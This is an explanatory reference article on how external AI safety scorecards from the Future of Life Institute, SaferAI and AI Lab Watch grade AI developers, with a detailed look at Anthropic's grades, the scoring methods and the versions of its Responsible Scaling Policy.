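# How Anthropic Scores in External AI Safety Ratings

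## Who grades AI developers on safety, and what do they grade?

An AI safety scorecard publicly grades or scores AI developers on their safety practices. Nonprofit groups and individual researchers produce these scorecards, and most date from 2024 or later. They concentrate on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Much of the grading concerns catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic has usually ranked first, though its marks on the main scorecards have been middling or low.

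### Voluntary promises and the Seoul summit

When the first scorecards appeared, few binding rules covered such risks, and the public had to rely mostly on the companies' own promises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023 that developers should publish policies for keeping severe risks at an acceptable level, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first such policy, published that September, was Anthropic's, as the research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

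A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says these frameworks usually cover how the company looks for risks, what level of model ability or risk calls for more protection, what that protection consists of, when the company would pause, and who decides.

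At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to publish a framework. By the time of Stelling and colleagues' assessment, twelve had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

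Nobody outside a company could enforce these promises. Each developer wrote its own terms, judged for itself whether it had kept them, and could revise them when it liked. Scorecards were an attempt to put some outside pressure on developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) argues in its summary that competition may reward profit over safety, and that visible, comparable grades can counter that incentive by affecting companies' reputations. Stelling and colleagues add that once one developer has made a specific promise, such as hiring outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to claim that the promise is impractical or premature.

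Some laws now cover AI developers' safety frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation, and California was still working out how to implement the law when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examined it in November 2026. Both laws rely on documents that the companies write themselves. A developer that fears the Californian fine has a reason to promise less, so a framework's wording matters more now than when frameworks were purely voluntary.

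### The three main scorecards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. The physicist Max Tegmark is its president. FLI published its first AI Safety Index, which covered six companies, in late 2024, and further editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The latest covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. FLI collects the evidence, and a panel of outside experts (seven in the current edition) sets the grades. The index is the only one of the three main scorecards with a regular schedule, and FLI describes it as a twice-yearly evaluation.

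SaferAI is a nonprofit based in France that specialises in AI risk management. The OECD's AI policy site lists Siméon Campos as its founder and Henry Papadatos as its managing director. SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024 and a second round in July 2025, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered. The study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues is a fuller version of that work, extended to all twelve published frameworks. SaferAI's researchers do the scoring. They disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which came third.

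AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it in 2024 without funding or affiliation to any company or organisation. He rebuilt its content from scratch in May 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. Readers can browse the site by company or topic, but it has no dated editions, unlike the other two. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any substitute he knew of.

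### Commitments, practice and behaviour

A scorecard can grade a company's written commitments, its documented practices, or how its models behave in tests. A written commitment might be a promise to commission an outside audit. Documented practices include whether the company released a report on a new model's risks, whether it let outsiders test the model, and what rules protect employees who raise concerns. To measure behaviour, testers run the model and count, for example, how often it complies with a harmful request.

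SaferAI now grades only written commitments. Its 2024 round also counted research papers and system cards, the reports that developers release alongside their models. The researchers dropped these for the later study because large companies publish more than small ones, and because a paper may describe something a company did only once. Stelling and colleagues give the example of open-ended red-teaming (a search for harmful behaviour without a fixed list of things to look for), which Anthropic described in 2022. If Anthropic's current framework doesn't mention the practice, graders can't tell whether the company still does it.

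Because of this choice, a company can earn marks for promises it breaks. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which such results normally appear. Conversely, a company with careful internal habits and a sparse public document will score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that outsiders cannot tell the cases apart without independent audits.

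FLI uses all three kinds of evidence. Its panel sees the frameworks, model reports, research papers, results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and the companies' answers to a survey about matters such as whistleblower protection. AI Lab Watch focuses more on documented practice. Stein-Perlman listed what developers should do and compared that with what they were doing.

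These choices can reverse the order of two companies. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, because Meta's framework has firmer language on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and FLI's latest grades are a C for Google DeepMind and a D+ for Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas AI Lab Watch and FLI also count things such as safety research and model cards. The scorecards that cover behaviour are more useful for judging which company behaves better, while SaferAI's is the better guide to what a company could later be held to.

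### Rank and absolute grade

A rank is a company's place among the companies compared, while an absolute grade measures the company against a fixed standard. Suppose four students take an exam with a pass mark of 60 and score 55, 40, 30 and 20. The student with 55 ranks first but still fails. If that student scores 45 the next term and the others' scores don't change, the student still ranks first despite doing worse. If a fifth student then joins and scores 70, the first student drops to second place with the same score.

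AI scorecards report both figures, and news coverage often doesn't distinguish between them. FLI asks its panel to grade against absolute performance standards. SaferAI takes its standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious hazards for decades. Stelling and colleagues call this standard aspirational, and no AI company would be expected to score near 100% on it today.

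FLI graded nine companies and SaferAI twelve, but only five appear on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. FLI includes Chinese developers and Mistral, which had published no framework for SaferAI to score. SaferAI includes Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller firms that FLI leaves out. A company that ranks first in both is therefore ahead of a somewhat different group in each.

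Percentages from different scorecards also can't be compared directly. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, once scored company safety policies against a list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gave the same two companies 34% and 18%. The two scorecards used different documents and different questions, so the gap is little evidence of whether either company became less careful. Companies also dispute the standards. When FLI placed Mistral last in July 2026, Mistral told Axios that the approach penalised open-weight developers like itself, whose customers can run and modify the models and choose their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

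### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Much of Anthropic's standing depends on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which is the only thing SaferAI grades. As Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original idea, the company publicly promised that it would neither build nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had protections that kept the risks acceptable.

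To make such a promise workable, a company has to say which models are dangerous enough to need more protection. Anthropic does this with capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research.

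The safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, includes automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on who may use a model without those filters, payments to people who report ways to bypass the filters, and security measures against theft of the model. In the first version of the policy, ASL also applied to models, but since version 2.0 the term has referred only to safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the levels as labels for its existing protections but stopped using them to define what future models will need. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and now prefers to describe the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

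Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, oversees how the company implements its Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves decisions to train or release models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and receives reports of possible breaches. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that explains the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The officer and the chief executive both approve each report.

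The Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from Anthropic's management. Anthropic designed it to elect a majority of its board and to have trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board consults the Trust before changing the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). If Anthropic's case for proceeding with a model depends heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Under the current RSP, the Trust can also demand an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

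Anthropic (2026) lists the main versions with the dates on which they took effect:

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First publication |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Introduced capability thresholds and matching required safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a weapons-related threshold and split the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the range of insider threats that ASL-3 security must cover |
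| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |

Version 3.0 also ended Anthropic's promise to hold back an inadequately protected model regardless of what competitors do. Four smaller revisions followed, the last of them version 3.4 in July 2026. SaferAI assessed version 2.2, so its scores don't reflect version 3. FLI's panel graded Anthropic in 2026, when version 3 was already in force.

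Anthropic's latest results from the two organisations are as follows.

| Scorecard | Evidence graded | Anthropic's result | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Commitments, practice and model behaviour | C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0) | 1st of 9 |
| SaferAI, in Stelling and colleagues | Written commitments in RSP version 2.2 | 34% | 1st of 12 |

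## How has Anthropic fared in the AI Safety Index?

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index. It received a C in December 2024 and a C+ in the three editions since mid-2025, with scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. Its grades in individual areas have changed much more than its overall score, partly because FLI changed what it measured and who did the grading.

### How FLI produces a grade

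The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began the Summer 2026 edition by choosing companies and indicators. It picked nine companies, mainly by their place on a public leaderboard of model performance, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. It sorted 37 indicators into six domains. An indicator is a single item on which FLI collects evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models.

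| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark results, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's published policy on catastrophic risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
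| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblower protection |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models, risks and incidents; positions on AI laws |

FLI's staff then compile the evidence into grading sheets. For each indicator, the sheets give a definition, the reason for including it, and facts about each company with links to the sources. Most of the facts come from the companies' own documents, and some from investigative journalism. The sheets also summarise relevant rules in China, the EU and several US states, so that reviewers know what the law already requires of companies.

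FLI uses a company survey to fill some of the gaps. On April 20, 2026, it emailed the companies 35 questions on matters they rarely disclose, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Replying is one of the Information Sharing indicators. Anthropic skipped the survey for the Summer 2025 edition and first completed it for the Winter 2025 edition. FLI cannot check what the companies tell it and assumes their official reports are truthful.

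On June 3, 2026, FLI sent the sheets and the survey replies to its seven reviewers. Each reviewer grades only the domains that fit their expertise and gives each company one letter per domain. FLI sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so in Risk Assessment one reviewer might care most about outside testing and another about the company's own experiments. FLI wants the experts to judge what is most critical, and it concedes that this makes grading less consistent. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

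The reviewers also get a description of each grade. For Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) defined an F as no serious engagement in the work and a D as assessments too weak to gauge the level of risk. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations. A B required very rigorous assessments in every risk area, with some outside assurance, and an A required a detailed understanding of all the risks a company's systems pose.

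The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converts letter grades to numbers as American universities do, with an A worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus or minus changes the score by about a third of a point. FLI averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domains. In the Summer 2025 report, for example, Anthropic's domain scores were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7, which average 2.64.

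Every domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. The four indicators in Existential Safety together carry the same weight as the ten in Information Sharing. In the overall score, a company can make up for having no credible plan for controlling superhuman AI by being open about its current products.

### The grades since December 2024

These are the overall results for the three companies that have led the index since mid-2025. They also took the top three places in the first edition, when Google DeepMind was second and OpenAI third.

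| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic's lead over the second-placed company has shrunk from 0.58 in the first edition to 0.38 in the latest. Most of the drop came in the Winter 2025 edition, when OpenAI gained 0.21 and Anthropic gained 0.03.

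The domain grades vary much more than the totals. FLI called the last domain Transparency & Communication in 2024.

| Domain | Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| | OpenAI | C | C | B | C+ |
| | Google DeepMind | C | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Current Harms | Anthropic | B- | B- | C+ | B- |
| | OpenAI | D+ | B | C- | C |
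| | Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Safety Frameworks | Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| | OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| | Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Existential Safety | Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| | OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| | Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| Governance & Accountability | Anthropic | C+ | A- | B- | B |
| | OpenAI | D+ | C- | C+ | C |
| | Google DeepMind | D+ | D | C- | C- |
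| Information Sharing | Anthropic | D+ | A- | A- | B+ |
| | OpenAI | D- | B | B | B- |
| | Google DeepMind | D | B | C | B- |

Anthropic has led at least five of the six domains in every edition, and all six in Winter 2025. In the other editions, it trailed xAI and Zhipu AI on transparency in 2024, and OpenAI on current harms in Summer 2025 and on risk assessment in Summer 2026, though both companies received a C+ on the latter.

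No Winter 2026 edition had appeared by December 2, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects. Both earlier winter editions came out in December, so a new one may appear soon.

### Why the score jumped in 2025

Anthropic's score rose by 0.51 between the first and second editions, its only large change so far. Information Sharing rose from 1.63 to 3.7 and Governance from 2.42 to 3.7. By this reference's calculation, those two gains alone would have raised the overall score by more than 0.51. Safety Frameworks also improved, from 1.67 to 2.15, but the other three domains fell, Existential Safety the most.

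The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had substantially revised the indicators in both domains where scores rose most. In 2024, it judged transparency by five indicators, including lobbying, testimony to policymakers and a Stanford University transparency score. In Summer 2025, it used six, most of them new. One new indicator was whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that steer its models, and only Anthropic and xAI received credit for that. In governance, FLI reduced the number of indicators from ten to five.

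OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gained about two points each in Information Sharing. Because all three leaders improved that much in seven months, the new questions probably explain more of the change than changes in the companies' conduct do. Risk Assessment is a better test of conduct because four of its six indicators stayed the same. Anthropic's score in that domain fell from 2.67 to 2.5.

In 2024, FLI also lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that did not engage with its survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta responded only by pointing to material that was already public. Even if FLI counted Anthropic's response as a failure to engage, the penalty would explain little of the later rise in its score, because one step at Anthropic's level is worth 0.3 or 0.4 of a point in that domain and at most 0.07 in the overall score.

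### What moved beneath the flat total

Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01 from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026, but its grades fell in two of the six domains, Risk Assessment and Information Sharing, and rose by one step in each of the other four.

Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade went from C+ to B and back to C+. In Summer 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, a controlled experiment on how much the model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. By the next edition Anthropic had stopped running these trials, and the Future of Life Institute listed this as a deterioration, but the grade still rose from 2.5 to 3.18. Reviewers that winter credited the three leading companies with well-designed experiments and strong efforts to draw out their models' full abilities, and noted Anthropic's relatively extensive payments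 for reports of flaws. The grading had no fixed weights, so reviewers could let those strengths outweigh the missing trial.

In Summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) reviewers still found good work in Anthropic's testing, but one complained of "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". OpenAI's grade also fell, from B to C+, even though FLI now ranked it first in the domain. Neither company had an independent audit in the winter edition either, so the drop in both grades may reflect stricter reviewers as much as worse testing.

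Anthropic's governance grade has taken the strangest path, from C+ to A-, then B-, then B. A change in the indicators probably had a large effect. In Summer 2025 the domain included lobbying on AI safety laws, which the Future of Life Institute's panel treated as a significant factor. Reviewers credited Anthropic for partly endorsing SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and for opposing a federal ban on state rules. They also credited xAI, whose chief executive had backed the same bill, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against regulation.

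For the Winter 2025 edition, FLI moved that subject to Information Sharing. Three of the four indicators left in Governance were about whistleblowing, and Anthropic had not yet published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's Governance grade fell from A- to B-, and xAI's fell from C- to D. The three companies that had lost marks for lobbying all improved: OpenAI from C- to C+, Google DeepMind from D to C-, and Meta from D- to D. The move could explain much of this pattern, but not all of it, since Google DeepMind, for example, had also disclosed more about its whistleblowing rules. Anthropic later published its policy, and its grade rose to a B in 2026.

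Anthropic's Current Harms score fell from 2.8 to 2.43 in the winter edition, partly because it began training its models on users' conversations by default, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Until August 2025, it was the only assessed company that did not do so. FLI had also replaced two robustness tests with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. OpenAI's score fell much further in that edition, from 3.0 to 1.77. In 2026, FLI added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and Anthropic returned to a B- despite reviewers' criticism of its military work.

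Safety Frameworks is the only domain where Anthropic has improved with every new edition, from 1.67 to 2.15 to 2.65 and then to a B-. The latest gain could be as small as 0.05, because FLI published only letter grades for the domains in Summer 2026 and a B- begins at 2.7. It came after Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause commitment. Reviewers sharply criticised that change but still judged the framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. The first edition had a separate indicator for conditional pauses. Later editions use four broad headings developed by SaferAI, and each reviewer decides how much a weaker pause promise should count within them. The index therefore overlaps with SaferAI's own scorecard in this domain, although FLI's panel sets the grades.

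### How far the editions can be compared

FLI has changed its indicators less in recent editions. It used 42 in the first edition and 33 in the second, with large changes between them. For Winter 2025 it removed two, added four and moved the one on lobbying, for a total of 35. One of the new indicators was whether a company had endorsed a statement on superintelligence that FLI itself had issued. For Summer 2026 it kept all 35 and added the two on incidents and military use. The last two editions are therefore the easiest to compare, at least outside Current Harms.

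The number of companies graded grew from six to nine over the same period, which should not affect grades set against an absolute standard. In 2024, FLI considered giving smaller firms a bonus of a third of a grade step but dropped the idea for simplicity. The bonus would not have changed the companies' ranking.

The panel's changing membership is a bigger problem. It had seven members, then six, eight and seven. Only Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have served every time. Two reviewers from the Winter 2025 panel were absent in Summer 2026, and one new member had joined.

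With so few graders, one reviewer can change a company's overall score. If one of four reviewers in a domain gives a company a B instead of a C+, the domain average rises by 0.175 and the overall score by about 0.03, which is three times the size of Anthropic's latest change. Differences of a few hundredths between editions are too small to show that a company became safer or less safe.

The models that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) assessed also changed, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first edition to Claude Opus 4 in the second and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the third. In its 2024 instructions to reviewers, FLI wrote that stronger abilities probably pose more risk and that industry leaders should meet a higher standard. If reviewers follow that advice, a company has to keep improving its safeguards to keep the same grade.

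### How a score becomes a letter

FLI's published letter grades are consistent with rounding each score down to the nearest grade. A B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3, so Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+. The domain grades follow the same rule. In 2024, Anthropic's 2.67 for Risk Assessment became a C+ and its 1.67 for Safety Frameworks became a D+, although both scores were 0.03 short of the next grade.

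The other obvious method is to round to the nearest letter. By this reference's own calculation, that would have changed some of the index's main results:

| Company and edition | Score | Published grade, rounded down | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Summer 2025 | 2.64 | C+ | B- |
| Anthropic, Winter 2025 | 2.67 | C+ | B- |
| Anthropic, Summer 2026 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI, Winter 2025 | 2.31 | C+ | C+ |
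| OpenAI, Summer 2026 | 2.28 | C | C+ |

If FLI did not round grades down, Anthropic would have had a B- in the last three editions, and FLI's statement that no company scored above a C+ would have been false. Rounding down is reasonable because it treats a grade as a level that a company must reach. But in Summer 2026, an extra quarter of a point in any one domain, which is less than a full grade step, would have raised Anthropic to a B-.

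OpenAI's fall from C+ to C also depends on rounding. Its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score dropped by 0.07, but its grade stayed at C.

The results chapter of the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 report lists two different grades for OpenAI: "C+, 2.28" in the text and a C in the table just below. The C is almost certainly right, because it fits the rounding rule and matches both the online edition of the index and Axios's coverage.

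The report has a second mismatch, in Existential Safety. The Future of Life Institute writes that no company exceeds a C- in this domain, but the best grade in its table is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. The sentence is literally true, but it makes the top grade sound one step higher than it was. The institute's two-page summary repeats the wording beside the same table.

### How much Existential Safety lowers the total

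Existential Safety is Anthropic's worst domain by a wide margin. FLI includes the domain because it considers planning for extreme risks a pressing need, though it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover the subject. Readers mainly interested in how a company handles its present models might reasonably look only at the other five domains.

By this reference's own calculation, Anthropic's average without Existential Safety would be between about 2.85 and 2.93, which is a B- under FLI's rounding. Its overall score of 2.66 is an average of six domains, so its domain scores add up to 15.96. Its D+ in Existential Safety means a score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7. Subtracting that from the total and dividing by five gives the new average. The same calculation gives OpenAI between 2.40 and 2.48 and Google DeepMind between 2.15 and 2.21, so the order of the three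 companies stays the same.

Leaving out Information Sharing, a strong domain where Anthropic has a B+, would lower its average to between about 2.45 and 2.53. Openness therefore contributes a good deal to its overall score, but its lead does not depend on either domain.

Anthropic's average across the five domains other than Existential Safety has slipped a little since mid-2025. It was 2.97 in Summer 2025 and between 2.94 and 3.00 in Winter 2025, slightly higher than in Summer 2026. The overall score has stayed level because Anthropic's grade in Existential Safety, its weakest domain, rose from D to D+.

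## How does SaferAI score Anthropic's policy?

SaferAI's researchers gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a score of 34%, the highest among twelve companies and one point above OpenAI's. The score comes from the March 2026 version of the study by Stelling and colleagues. Unlike FLI, SaferAI gave each of its 65 criteria a fixed weight and published its reasons for every mark.

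### How 65 marks become one percentage

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. They follow a framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues adapted from other high-risk industries in 2025.

Risk identification is how a company finds and understands dangers. SaferAI checks whether the company covers the risks that researchers already discuss and searches for risks that nobody has listed yet. It also checks for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how an AI model could lead to harm.

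Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would notice it was nearing that limit. SaferAI wants the company to state the limit, called a risk tolerance, and turn it into pairs of thresholds, each requiring safeguards of a certain strength once a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a company could require that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeed. A company that can't reach the required strength should stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

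Risk treatment covers safeguards, including security against theft of the model, measures against misuse, and evidence that a very capable model would not escape its developer's control. The company also has to keep checking that the safeguards work after release. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the company, and what it tells the public.

SaferAI scores every criterion at one of seven levels. A company gets 0% if its safety framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely does, 25% for partial coverage with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. It gets 75% if only minor gaps remain, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for exemplary work. The steps are smaller at the two ends because SaferAI thought it important to distinguish a complete absence from a token mention.

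The overall score is a weighted average of these marks. For some criteria, a company can reach the same goal in two ways, and SaferAI counts the one with the higher score. For example, a company that doesn't test its models rigorously itself can still earn full marks by having outsiders do it.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Together they read over 100 pages of company documents and gave 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. Each score comes with quotations from the company's framework, an explanation, and suggestions for improvement, so readers can see where they disagree.

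A company that writes "we will" gets a higher mark than one that writes "we may consider", because loose wording gives outsiders little to hold the company to. The researchers don't apply this rule mechanically, though. Stelling and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example of the loose wording behind its low score, but the sentence containing that phrase earned it 75%, the best mark of any company, for checking whether its safeguards still work.

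The marks also depend much more on whether the document includes a process than on how good that process is. A company can earn a good mark for having capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

### Marking one criterion

One of SaferAI's criteria for risk analysis is that a company should state its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every kind of risk it covers. For example, it could give an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons, or describe a scenario it is determined to prevent.

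Meta got 75%, the highest mark, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it gives figures for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing comparable for losing control over its models. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Only Meta, xAI and OpenAI reached 50%, so Anthropic got 25% at most.

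SaferAI's criteria vary widely in weight. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a scoring table that shows some of the weights SaferAI was using in mid-2025. Known risks made up 40% of the risk identification dimension, split evenly between whether the company covers the risks in the research literature and whether it explains why it leaves some out. Each of these two criteria counted for 5% of the overall score, while a criterion on the expertise of the company's own testers counted for only about 1%.

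Anthropic scored 50% for covering known risks and 10% for explaining what it left out. The average, 30%, was its score for known risks as a whole. If SaferAI had raised the first score by one level, to 75%, Anthropic's overall score would have risen by 1.25 points, which is more than its current lead over OpenAI.

### A lead that rests on governance

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Effect on Anthropic's overall lead |
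|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | −1.5 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | −1.75 points |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | +0.75 points |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | +3.5 points |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | +1 point |

Anthropic came first in risk treatment and risk governance, and second in risk identification. In risk analysis it tied with Google DeepMind and xAI, behind OpenAI and Meta. Its 49% for governance is the highest score any company received in any dimension. It earned much of that score by naming an officer to oversee the policy, giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role, and protecting employees who report breaches.

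If SaferAI left governance out of the score, OpenAI would be ahead, with an average of 33% over the other three dimensions to Anthropic's 29%. If it dropped either risk identification or risk analysis instead, Anthropic would lead by more than three points, and if it dropped risk treatment, Anthropic would still lead by a third of a point.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the weight SaferAI gives governance, which is now 25% of the total. If that weight fell below about 19% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. Without governance, G42 would fall from third place to behind both Meta and Google DeepMind.

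There is a good argument for giving governance this much weight. Stelling and colleagues write that strong governance can keep competition from gradually weakening a company's safety practices, and a promise means little unless someone at the company is responsible for keeping it. But even a conscientious officer can only enforce the limits in the policy, and Anthropic scored just 21% in the dimension that covers those limits. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks are a better starting point than Anthropic's for a reader who cares most about whether a company has said how much risk is too much.

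Some figures in the study's text differ from those in its tables. In one passage, Meta is first in risk analysis with 30%, but in the tables OpenAI is first with 28% and Meta is second with 27%. The tables are probably right, because Meta's overall score of 21% is consistent with 27% in risk analysis, while 30% would have made it 22%. Meta did score 22% overall in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, so the 30% may be left over from that round.

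### Scores for successive versions of the policy

SaferAI has rated Anthropic at least four times:

| Date | RSP version | Material graded | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2, 2024 | 1.0 | All public documents | 2.2 out of 5 ("moderate") |
| Later in October 2024 | 2.0 | All public documents | 1.9 out of 5 ("weak") |
| July 17, 2025 | 2.1 or 2.2 | Safety framework only | 35% ("weak") |
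| March 2026 | 2.2 | Safety framework only | 34% |

In its first ratings, SaferAI assessed six companies on how they searched their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risk, as Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic was the only company rated "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak". xAI got zero because, according to Campos, it had published barely anything on risk management.

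Anthropic replaced its policy with version 2.0 less than two weeks later. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced" and said it had also refined how it judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

SaferAI considered the new version a step backwards. It cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which put the company in the "weak" category with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SaferAI mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with more general descriptions, so outsiders had to trust the company to fill in the details sensibly.

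Both sides had a point. Nobody knows exactly which tests will reveal a dangerous model two years from now, and a company that commits to the wrong test may end up following a rule that no longer protects anyone. But a flexible policy is much easier to follow, because the company decides later what it requires. SaferAI looks at what a company has committed to do, so its method will usually penalise a change like this even when the company has good technical reasons for it.

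In July 2025, SaferAI switched to percentages and to the 65 criteria. It rated twelve companies in that round and found weak or very weak risk management at all of them, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%.

Anthropic's scores can look like a steady decline if its 2024 scores are converted from the old five-point scale to percentages. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Meta's 2024 score as 14%, which would be 0.7 on the old scale. The same conversion puts Anthropic's two 2024 scores at 44% and 38%, so it would have dropped to 35% in 2025 and 34% in 2026.

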